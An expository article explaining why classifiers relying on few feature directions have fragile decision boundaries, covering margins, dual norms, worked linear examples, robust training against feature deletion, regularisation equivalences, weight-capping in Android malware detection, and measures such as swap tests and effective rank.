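# Why classifiers that rely on a few feature directions have fragile decision boundaries

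## Classifiers, feature directions and decision boundaries

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. Most categories differ in several ways, so many different rules would usually match those labels about equally well, but training often produces a rule that uses only a few of the differences. Such a classifier can do very well on examples that resemble its training data but fail when one of those few differences disappears, even if the input still contains plenty of other evidence for the correct class.

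### Scores, boundaries and margins

Most classifiers use scores to choose a class. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score $s(x)$ from the input $x$ and predicts one class if the score is above a threshold and the other if below. The threshold is zero by convention, and adding a constant to the score moves it there. With more classes, the classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

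The decision boundary is the set of points where the answer switches. For two classes that means $s(x) = 0$. For many classes, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, write the boundary between classes $k$ and $\ell$ as the points where $f_k(x) - f_\ell(x) = 0$, the two scores being tied. (Strictly, the answer switches there only if no third class scores higher.)

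The simplest score is linear, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Its boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more) and perpendicular to the weight vector $w$, whereas a neural network's boundary can curve.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. It depends on how one measures distance and on which changes one allows. Take $s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the input $(2, 1)$, whose score is 10. In Euclidean distance, the boundary is $10/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 2$ away. If only $x_1$ may change, it is $10/3 \approx 3.3$ away. If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate (the $\ell_\infty$ norm, common in work on adversarial attacks), it is $10/(3+4) \approx 1.4$ away. If the weight on $x_2$ were zero, no change to $x_2$ alone would flip the answer.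 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues include the allowed changes in their definition, where the margin of $x$ *in a set $S$* is the length of the smallest change from $S$ that alters the classifier's answer.

"Margin" also has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the data, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $f$ the score. This margin is in units of score, so for a linear classifier, doubling every weight and the constant doubles the margin without changing the distance to the boundary.

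### Representations and heads

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector at a given layer is the input's representation at that layer, and the raw input is the simplest representation. The last part of the network, the head, turns the final representation into class scores. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) write the network as $g = c \circ \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is an encoder that produces the representation and $c$ is a linear head.

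The boundary between two classes is flat in the final representation, even where it is highly curved in the input space. The encoder can also turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the representation, so a margin that is large in the representation may be tiny in the input space.

The split also lets people reuse a pretrained encoder for a new task, and they often do this by leaving the encoder unchanged and training only a new head. Morwani and colleagues do this with an image network that describes each picture by 2,048 numbers, so training determines only how the head uses those numbers.

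### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, and a feature direction is the direction in which the input or its representation moves as that property varies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. A network may learn to represent furriness as one direction in a layer, so that an input's position along that direction measures how furry its subject is.

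This picture is a contested approximation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect many cases where language models represent a property as a direction. They also collect cases where models use other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week and a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition. They argue that "property P is a direction" is a definite claim only when one specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of P.

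The weights a classifier uses to detect a property need not point in the direction in which that property moves the representation. Suppose a furrier animal moves a two-number representation by $(1, 100)$, but the second number also varies widely with the lighting. A sensible head would then use weights $(1, 0)$, which detect furriness well even though they are almost perpendicular to $(1, 100)$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that such near-perpendicular pairs are possible in general, but not if both vectors must have lengths close to 1.

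Morwani and colleagues use the example of telling swans from bears, where colour, shape or background alone would be enough. A simple representation could consist of three numbers, each about $+1$ for a typical swan and $-1$ for a typical bear: whiteness $c$, how watery the background is $g$, and how swan-like the outline is $h$. A classifier that uses the score $s = c$ and one that uses $s = c + g + h$ agree on ordinary photographs.

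*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the polar bear as an exception to the colour rule. A polar bear standing on grass has $c = +1$, $g = -1$ and $h = -1$. The colour classifier labels it "swan", but the pooled score is $-1$, so the other classifier labels it "bear". When several features each predict the label, one can fail without changing the answer. This redundancy helps to the extent that the features fail separately. If the polar bear is swimming, $g$ is also $+1$, the pooled score is $+1$, and both classifiers are wrong.

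### Three counts that are easy to mix up

How many directions does a classifier "use"? People answer this with at least three different numbers.

One is the spread, the number of directions in which the data or the representation varies at all. A photograph may have a million pixels, but realistic photographs fill only a thin region of the space of all pixel patterns. The dimension of that region is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, and it is hard to measure. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that intrinsic dimension cannot grow from one layer to the next in almost any standard network. The usual estimators report a rise through the early layers, so they must be measuring something else.

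Even a correct value for the spread would not reveal what the classifier relies on. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) finds that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties the task doesn't need. A property's share of the variance doesn't measure its importance either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network computes an easy and a hard property equally perfectly, yet the easy one accounts for far more of the variance. Nor does a low-dimensional final layer mean that the earlier layers combined only a few cues. In neural collapse, which *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* (2025) takes as a starting point, the number of classes alone determines the dimension of the subspace that holds the final layer's separating boundaries.

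We can also count the directions that the classifier's *output* depends on. To test a chosen set of directions, we keep an input's components along them, replace its remaining components with those of another input, and measure how much the score changes. If the score hardly changes, the output depends almost entirely on the chosen directions.

The remaining number counts independent pieces of evidence about the label. "Independent" here means independent once the label is known: among swans alone, the colour of the bird tells one nothing about the background, and the same holds among bears. Under that condition, which Morwani and colleagues call the independent features model, evidence simply adds up. By Bayes' theorem,

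$$\log\frac{p(\text{swan}\mid x)}{p(\text{bear}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{swan})}{p(\text{bear})} + \sum_i \log\frac{q_i(x_i\mid \text{swan})}{q_i(x_i\mid \text{bear})},$$

where $q_i(x_i \mid \text{swan})$ is the probability of the value $x_i$ among swans. Each feature contributes one term to the sum. A thousand white pixels on a swan's back, by contrast, are a thousand numbers and roughly one piece of evidence, since anything that darkens one of them darkens the rest. (Independence in the training data is also no promise about the future. A new camera can disturb colour and outline together.)

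Narrow dependence is the case where the output depends on far fewer directions than there are independent pieces of evidence.

Taken too literally, that would count every linear classifier as narrow, because a single linear score depends on exactly one direction, $w$, whatever the weights are. The pooled score $c + g + h$ is also one direction, but it combines three pieces of evidence and is not narrow in any useful sense. It differs from the colour score in what it leaves unused. If the three features are equally informative and equally noisy, removing the sum $c + g + h$ leaves only differences such as $c - g$, which have the same distribution for swans and bears, whereas removing $c$ leaves background and shape, each of which identifies the animal by itself. The number of directions a classifier uses is therefore informative only when combined with a test of whether the remaining directions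 still predict the label.

### Ways a feature can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes changes in how common the classes are (more bears, fewer swans) from changes in what members of a class look like.

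| Change | What happens to the feature $x_i$ | Example: colour of swans and bears |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | becomes a constant, or a random value unrelated to the label | silhouettes against a sunset |
| Shift of the mean | becomes $x_i + a$, with the same $a$ for both classes | evening light that turns every animal browner |
| Reversal | values typical of one class become typical of the other | a zoo with only black swans and polar bears |
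| Random noise | becomes $x_i + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random and zero on average | a grainy sensor |
| Adversarial perturbation | the whole input becomes $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ chosen to change the answer | a tint too faint to notice, computed from the classifier's own parameters |

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also counts cases with values that the training data never contained, such as a swan under pink stage lights.

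Deleting the correlation between an attribute and the label and reversing it are different degrees of the same change. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) write $\zeta$ for the probability that the attribute agrees with the label. A classifier that uses only colour, and reads it without error, has an accuracy of exactly $\zeta$. If 95% of the training photographs show white swans or dark bears, and the rest show dark swans or white bears, it scores 95% on them. When colour is unrelated to species, $\zeta$ is 0.5 and the classifier does no better than chance. When $\zeta$ is 0.05, it gets 95% of the animals wrong, which is much worse than having no colour information.

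Defining an adversarial perturbation requires specifying which changes the attacker may make. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call this set $\Delta$ and take it to be all changes up to a given size $\epsilon$ in a given norm. They add that the right $\Delta$ depends on the application, and that other researchers have studied rotations and smooth deformations. The perturbation must also leave the true label unchanged, which rules out repainting a bear as a swan.

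A *spurious* feature predicts the label in training but not under the shift of interest, while a *stable* feature keeps its relation to the label. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this distinction using conditional independence: in training, the spurious part of the input adds information about the target beyond what the core part carries, and in deployment it adds none. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from shortcut learning, which begins when a model relies on that correlation.

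*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds three competing notions of a shortcut in the literature: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that small adversarial changes can disturb. A feature can fit one of these notions but not another. For example, a faint fur texture might identify bears in every zoo, yet disappear under a perturbation too small to see.

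Calling a classifier robust is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of change it is robust to. The colour-only classifier, for example, is perfectly robust to changes of background. Modas (2022) notes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarially perturbed inputs, protects mostly against the kind of perturbation it used and may do little against ordinary blur or noise. Wang and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on spurious features, so that it becomes more robust to one kind of change but less robust to another.

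### The claim, and the reason to doubt it

The claim to be tested is that relying on a few feature directions makes a classifier's decision boundary fragile. Shah and colleagues argue that a boundary that uses all the predictive features can lie further from the data than one that uses only the simplest, and that a classifier with one feature has no other to use when that feature fails. They suspect that much of the brittleness of real networks comes from simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on features that need only a simple boundary.

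Some robust classifiers use *fewer* directions, which is the main reason to doubt that relying on only a few makes a decision boundary fragile. Tsipras and colleagues construct a task with one strong feature that agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features that each barely predict it. Combining the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can change every feature slightly can make all the weak ones point to the wrong label at once, so a robust classifier uses only the strong feature and gets 95%. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports that small models represent fewer features after adversarial training, and that the ones they drop are weak and easily disturbed, though these models reconstruct their inputs and don't classify anything. Perhaps the number of directions matters less than how strong each feature is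 and how likely the features are to fail together.

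## The linear case: what concentrated weight does to a score

We can calculate exactly how much losing or altering a feature changes a linear score. We can therefore consider separately how many features a classifier uses, how strong each one is, and how likely several are to fail together.

### How a shift moves the score

If an input moves from $x$ to $x + d$, the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ changes by

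$$w \cdot d = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_n d_n.$$

The change in score does not depend on the constant $b$ or the starting point $x$. Changing a feature moves the score in proportion to that feature's weight, and changes with opposite effects offset each other.

To reach the boundary, a shift must bring the score to zero, so $w \cdot d$ has to equal $-s(x)$. The margin is the length of the shortest shift that does this. For any way of measuring length $\|d\|$, let $\|w\|_*$ be the largest value that $w \cdot d$ can take when $\|d\| \le 1$. Mathematicians call this the *dual norm* of $w$. A shift of length $r$ changes the score by at most $r\|w\|_*$, and the best-aimed shift achieves that, so

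$$\text{distance to the boundary} = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The formula is old. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for the nearest point on a plane, in any norm, to fit planes that separate two sets of points. Three norms matter here:

| Norm of the shift | What it measures | Dual norm of $w$ | Most damaging shift of a given length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | the total of all the absolute changes | the largest absolute weight | puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight |
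| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length | the Euclidean length of $w$ | changes each feature in proportion to its weight |
| $\ell_\infty$ | the largest change to any one feature | the sum of the absolute weights | changes every feature by the same amount, each in the harmful direction |

In the previous section's example, where $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$, the $\ell_1$ distance is $10/4 = 2.5$. When features can only be 0 or 1, the $\ell_1$ length of a shift is the number of features that change.

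### Ten features, four classifiers

Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and ten features. Feature 1 has an average of 3 in the positive class and $-3$ in the negative class. The other nine have averages of 1 and $-1$. Every feature also has its own independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Consider four classifiers, all with $b = 0$:

- A uses feature 1 only.
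- B uses the nine weak features, each with weight 1.
- C uses everything, with weight 3 on feature 1 and weight 1 on each of the others.
- D uses everything with equal weights of 1.

C is the best possible classifier for this data. In the previous section's log-odds formula, feature $i$ contributes $2\mu_i x_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average in the positive class, so the ideal weights are proportional to these averages.

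The score of a positive example is Gaussian with mean $w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. The error rate is therefore $\Phi(-w \cdot \mu / \|w\|_2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. The ratio $w \cdot \mu / \|w\|_2$ is $3/1 = 3$ for A, $9/3 = 3$ for B, $18/\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$ for C and $12/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.79$ for D.

| Error rate when... | A | B | C | D |
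|---|---|---|---|---|
| the data resemble the training data | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| feature 1 is always zero | 50% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| feature 1 has reversed | 99.87% | 0.13% | 50% | 2.9% |
| every feature has moved by 1 toward the wrong class | 2.3% | 50% | 7.9% | 26% |
| every feature has extra independent noise (standard deviation 1) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.13% | 0.4% |

A and B have no feature in common, yet a test on ordinary data gives them the same error rate. They come apart only when something changes. Without feature 1, A's score is always exactly zero and its answer is a coin toss. C still has the nine weak features and does as well as B. (This assumes that the missing feature reads zero. If it reads pure noise instead, C multiplies the noise by 3 and its error rises to 1.7%.)

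Reversal harms C much more. Feature 1 now contributes $-9$ to the average score of a positive example and the other nine features together contribute $+9$, so the total is zero. C was optimal in training but now does no better than guessing, even though nine of its ten features are intact. D makes about seven times as many errors as C on ordinary data, but its error rate there is still below one in ten thousand, and under reversal it is only 2.9%. Training can't reveal this tradeoff, because the training data contains no sign that feature 1 might reverse.

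The distances from the average positive example to the boundary show the same thing without any reference to a particular failure:

| Distance to the boundary | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The best possible weights are different for each norm. In $\ell_1$, equal weights are best, and the distance is the sum of the class averages, $3 + 9 = 12$. In $\ell_2$, C's weights are best. In $\ell_\infty$, using only feature 1 is best. Spreading the weight makes the score less sensitive to changes in a few features but more sensitive to small changes in all of them.

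The smallest $\ell_1$ attack on C lowers feature 1 from 3 to $-3$, a change of 6, which is the same change as the reversal in the error table. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ attack on B lowers each weak feature from 1 to 0. Each change is one standard deviation and would look like ordinary noise in any single feature, but all nine have the same sign and together they remove the entire score. The same mechanism is at work in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

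The attacker has to coordinate the changes. If each weak feature instead moved up or down by 1 at random, B's score would typically change by about 3 rather than 9, because most of the changes would cancel. Independent noise affects the score in proportion to the Euclidean length of $w$, which is why A and B are alike in the last row of the error table.

Spreading the weight protects a classifier only if the change to each feature is limited. Without a limit, changing a single weak feature is enough to flip B too, though that feature would have to move from 1 to $-8$, nine standard deviations from its usual value.

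### When the weak features fail together

B seems safe from isolated faults because many features would have to fail separately, but under a shared fault its nine weights of 1 act like a single weight of 9. Suppose the nine weak features are readings from nine sensors on one power supply. If the supply fails and they all read zero, B's error rate is 50%, while A, C and D are at 0.13%. If a wiring fault reverses all nine readings, B gets 99.87% wrong, C gets 50% wrong, and D, which gives nine-tenths of its weight to these features, gets 97% wrong.

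This may not be visible in the training data. While the power stays on, the nine sensors have independent noise, so they pass any test of independence given the label.

In other cases the dependence is already present in training. At the extreme, the nine weak features are copies of one measurement, with identical noise. B's score is then nine times that measurement, and its error rate is 16%. C's error rate is 2.9%, which is worse than using feature 1 alone, because C counts the same evidence nine times. The best classifier keeps the weight of 3 on feature 1 and divides a total weight of 1 among the copies, which lowers the error rate to 0.08%.

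Real features usually fall somewhere in between. If the noise in any two of $n$ equally good features has correlation $\rho$, their average is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent features. With $\rho = 0.1$, the nine weak features are worth five, and B's error rate rises from 0.13% to 1.3%. Adding more features of the same kind helps less and less, since even infinitely many would be worth only $1/\rho = 10$ independent ones. So a classifier with thousands of non-zero weights may have very little redundant evidence behind it.

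### Training for the worst deletion

Ordinary training favors weights like C's because it is based on the assumption that features will behave in use as they did in training. In the 2000s, several researchers tried to make training account for features that fail. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) considers features that vanish, such as a word like "hurricane" that identifies this month's spam but is gone by next month, or a camera pixel that dies.

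Globerson and Roweis set up a game between two players. The first chooses the weights $w$. The second sees the weights and sets $K$ features in each training example to zero, choosing those whose removal does the most harm. The first player wants weights that still work well after this deletion. Harm is measured by the *hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w \cdot x)$, which is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and grows linearly below that. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, minimises the same loss plus a penalty on the squared length of $w$.

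Feature $j$ contributes $y w_j x_j$ to the correct answer, so the second player does the most harm by deleting the $K$ features with the largest contributions. For the average positive example above and $K = 1$, this lowers A's score from 3 to 0, B's from 9 to 8, C's from 18 to 9 and D's from 12 to 9.

Finding the best weights is harder, since the deletions depend on the weights. Globerson and Roweis first allow fractional deletions, which changes nothing, because the worst case is always a set of whole deletions. They then replace the second player's maximisation by an equivalent minimisation (its linear-programming dual), so that both players' problems become one:

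$$\min_{w,t,z,v}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i + t_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i \ge K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the errors relative to the penalty, and $t_i$ is the loss of score that the deletions cause in example $i$. One can read $z_i$ as a cut-off and $v_{ij}$ as the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds it. For C's average positive example, feature 1 contributes 9 and the other nine features contribute 1 each. With $K = 1$ and a cut-off of 1, feature 1 exceeds the cut-off by 8, and $1 + 8 = 9$ is the largest contribution.

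This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably, but with $n$ examples and $d$ features it has on the order of $nd$ variables, while an ordinary SVM has about $n + d$. In 2006 that limited the method to roughly a thousand examples and a thousand features. Globerson and Roweis also considered a milder game in which the second player must delete the same features from every example. This is closer to what happens when a sensor fails, but they found no efficient way to solve it unless the number of possible deletions is small enough to try them all.

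Their toy experiment resembles the ten-feature example. It had 20 features, and in the true rule feature 1 had a weight of 5 and every other feature had a weight of $-2$. They trained their classifier with $K = 1$, trained an ordinary SVM on the same data, and then deleted feature 1 from test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose while the robust classifier's stayed roughly constant, and all the errors were between about 20% and 30%. The gap could not have been large, because feature 1 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance of the true score ($25$ out of $25 + 19 \times 4 = 101$).

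For a more realistic test, they used 12 pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM confused more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9. They trained on just 50 images of each digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Both methods' error rose from roughly 10% toward 40%, but the robust classifier's rose less. The best $K$ was smaller than the number of pixels deleted. With 50 random deletions, performance on 4s and 7s improved up to $K = 25$. This makes sense, because random deletions do far less harm than chosen ones. When the second player chose which 50 pixels to delete, a 5 looked much like a 3. The game is arguably too pessimistic in that case, since the deletion also removes the evidence a person would use.

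The spam experiments used two collections, one of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms and one of 5,000 emails described by 185 terms, again with only 50 training examples. On the first, the robust classifier beat the SVM even when no terms were deleted. On the second, it beat the SVM with up to 20 terms deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than labeling every email legitimate, which is wrong about 40% of the time.

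These results support the mechanism, but the experiments were small and their setup favored the method. Globerson and Roweis chose $K$ using held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data, which a real spam filter would not have. They also note that the advantage on unaltered spam could have arisen because the language of the emails was changing or because the SVM had overfitted to its 50 examples. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) later studied corrupted as well as missing features in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*.

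### Regularisation as a bet on what will change

Most people who train linear classifiers add a penalty on the size of the weights, called *regularisation*, rather than solve a game. They usually justify the penalty as a way to avoid overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that adding a penalty can be equivalent to solving the game.

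Suppose an adversary can shift the training examples by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, as long as the lengths of these shifts add up to at most $c$. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then minimising the worst-case hinge loss,

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_* \le c}\ \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big),$$

is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty of $c\|w\|$:

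$$\min_{w,b}\ c\|w\| + \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big).$$

The reason is short. A shift of length $r$ can raise the hinge loss of an example by at most $r\|w\|$. For an example that the classifier already gets wrong, the loss rises by exactly that amount if the shift has the worst direction. There is always at least one such example when the data are not separable, so the adversary can spend the whole budget on it and add $c\|w\|$ to the total. (With separable data, the adversary may have to use up some of the budget before any loss appears, and the penalty is then only an upper bound.)

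The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm that limits the shifts, as in the distance formula. Penalising the Euclidean length of $w$ helps against shifts of limited Euclidean length, which favours C in the ten-feature example. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights helps against small changes to every feature and favours A, while penalising the largest absolute weight helps against changes concentrated in a few features and favours D. The choice of regulariser therefore reflects an assumption, intentional or not, about the kind of change that will occur.

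Xu and colleagues point out that the standard choice of norm assumes disturbances are equally large in all directions. When they aren't, they suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the norm to fit the differences. This is sensible for everyday variation, but it can't reveal a fault that never occurs in the training data, like the shared power failure above.

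*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), by the same three researchers, gives a similar result for the Lasso, a linear regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The Lasso is the best response to an adversary who can disturb each feature separately, up to a fixed amount per feature, so a method that concentrates weight on a few features does provide a form of robustness. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes this result.

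The same work also proves that the Lasso is not *stable*, where a learning method is stable if removing one training example never changes its loss on any input by much. The proof gives the Lasso two identical copies of every feature. A weight of 1 on the first copy has the same penalty as a weight of 1 on the second, or ½ on each, so the Lasso's objective is the same for all three. The proof then adds one training example with a label of 0 in which the first copies are all zero and the second copies are not. With this example present, putting all the weight on the first copies is optimal and predicts it perfectly. Without it, putting all the weight on the second copies is also optimal, but the prediction for that same input can then be as bad as the method's predictions ever get, however much training data there is.

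A penalty on the squared weights instead leads the method to split the weight between redundant features, because a weight of 1 on one copy gives a penalty of 1, whereas ½ on each gives only $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. The method's instability shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the number $m$ of training examples grows. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extended the result from the Lasso to sparse methods in general, showing that no method can be both sparse and stable.

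Stability in this sense concerns changes to the training data, so the theorem doesn't directly imply that a sparse classifier will fail on altered inputs. But it does imply that when several features carry the same information, a trivial difference in the training data can determine which of them a sparse classifier uses. Two sparse classifiers trained on almost identical data may then fail when completely different features are corrupted.

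### Evenly spread weights in malware detection

In malware detection, the adversary is real and changes to a few features are the natural threat. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) studies Drebin, an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin describes each app by a long list of yes/no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages, and classifies the list with a linear SVM. To evade detection, an attacker can add harmless permissions or function calls to the malware, or remove some of the suspicious ones. Every change risks breaking the app, so the attacker wants to change as few features as possible, which is an $\ell_1$ budget.

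If the attacker changes $K$ yes/no features, the score can fall by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, and so by at most $K$ times the largest one. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained Sec-SVM, an SVM with a cap on the size of every weight. They compared it with an ordinary SVM and with an older method of spreading the weight, which averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features.

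The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, and the researchers kept the 10,000 most informative features. They set each detector to flag 1% of benign apps by mistake. Without an attack, the averaged SVMs detected more than 96% of the malware, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM did slightly worse. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows the weights and changes the most heavily weighted features first. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall that far. The largest weights were about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged SVMs and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

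Changes that did not target the weights had much less effect. When the researchers used a commercial tool to disguise malware without regard to the detector, these three detectors still caught at least 90% of it. However, an attacker who changes enough features can make a malicious app's feature list almost identical to a benign app's, and then no classifier that uses only those features can separate them, whatever its weights.

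The advantage of even weights also depends on which changes the attacker can make, as the distance formula implies. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) found that SVMs with a penalty on the largest weight could be far more secure than standard SVMs when attackers changed a few features, but recommended the standard SVM as a good compromise when attackers were more likely to change many features slightly. By contrast, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, defended against the second kind of attack by making the input to a linear classifier sparser.

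Capping weights can help even when there is no attacker. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) identified the features that contributed most to Drebin's decline as apps changed over the years, and limited their weights. The resulting classifier held up better over time, although the researchers set the limits by rules of thumb.

A single change to an app could lower its score from the ordinary SVM in Drebin by up to 2.5. SVM training stops penalizing a malicious app once its score reaches 1, so one change could be enough to move such an app across the decision boundary. Yet by most measures, the SVM would not have appeared to rely on a few features. The feature that attacks changed most often, a function call for reading the text of an SMS, carried only 0.25% of the total absolute weight.

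## How to measure how many directions a classifier uses

Researchers can tell how much a linear classifier like the one in Drebin relies on each feature by reading its weights. In a neural network, a feature affects the output through thousands of weights in several layers, so no single weight measures how much the output depends on that feature. Researchers therefore usually change part of the input and measure how the output changes.

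### Defining narrow dependence

Morwani and colleagues give a formal definition of narrow dependence, which they call *low-dimensional simplicity bias*. It uses a projection matrix $P$, which keeps an input's components along $k$ chosen directions and removes the rest. The complementary matrix $P_\perp = I - P$ keeps what $P$ removes, so $x = Px + P_\perp x$. A model $f$ that takes $d$ numbers as input is narrow if some $P$ meets three conditions:

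- **Few directions:** $k$ is much smaller than $d$.
- **Swapping:** $f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1)$ for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the data. In other words, replacing everything outside $P$ barely changes the output.
- **Leftover evidence:** a new model trained only on $P_\perp x$ still predicts the label accurately.

Without the condition on leftover evidence, every linear classifier would count as narrow, and so would a network that had correctly learned to ignore noise.

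In the ten-feature example, classifier A uses only the strong feature. A new model can reach an error rate of 0.13% using the other nine, weak features, so A is narrow. Classifier C has the best possible weights. The classes don't differ outside its weight direction, so a new model restricted to what remains can only guess, and C is not narrow. Classifier D gives all ten features equal weight, but it is also narrow by this definition. Its weights are not quite ideal, and they leave enough evidence for a new model to reach an error rate of 2.9%. The definition is about whether a classifier leaves evidence unused, which can happen even when it spreads its weight across many features.

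### The swap test

To test a given $P$:

1. Draw two labelled examples at random, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$.
2. Build the mixed input $\tilde x = Px_1 + P_\perp x_2$.
3. Check whether the classifier's answer on $\tilde x$ matches $y_1$, and whether it matches $y_2$.
4. Repeat for many pairs and compute both accuracies.

For example, suppose $P$ keeps only an animal's colour, $x_1$ is a typical swan $(1, 1, 1)$, and $x_2$ is a typical bear $(-1, -1, -1)$. The mixed input is $(1, -1, -1)$, the polar bear from earlier, so the colour classifier's answer matches $y_1$ and the pooled classifier's matches $y_2$.

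If a classifier depends only on $P$, its answers match $y_1$ as often as they did before the swap. They match $y_2$ at the chance rate, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 10% for ten.

Shah and colleagues introduced these *randomised accuracies* for artificial data whose features they knew. They also compared the raw scores before and after a swap, which is useful because a score can move most of the way to the boundary without changing the predicted class. Morwani and colleagues measure this movement as $\|f(\tilde x) - f(x_1)\| / \|f(x_1)\|$.

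### Finding the directions

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which directions to put in $P$. The network's first layer, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$, can suggest some. The singular value decomposition of $W$ gives perpendicular input directions $v_i$, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$. The layer stretches a change along $v_i$ by a factor of $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is zero, the layer erases that change and no later layer can recover it. So if only a few singular values are large, their directions are natural candidates for $P$.

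Singular values in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so the ordinary rank of $W$, which counts all the non-zero ones, is not very informative. The *effective rank* takes their sizes into account:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single non-zero one gives 1. If the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 12, so the shares $p_i$ are 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083. The effective rank is then about 2.3.

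Some researchers, including Zhang, Chan and colleagues in *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), don't square the singular values. The effective rank in the last example is then about 3.5, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

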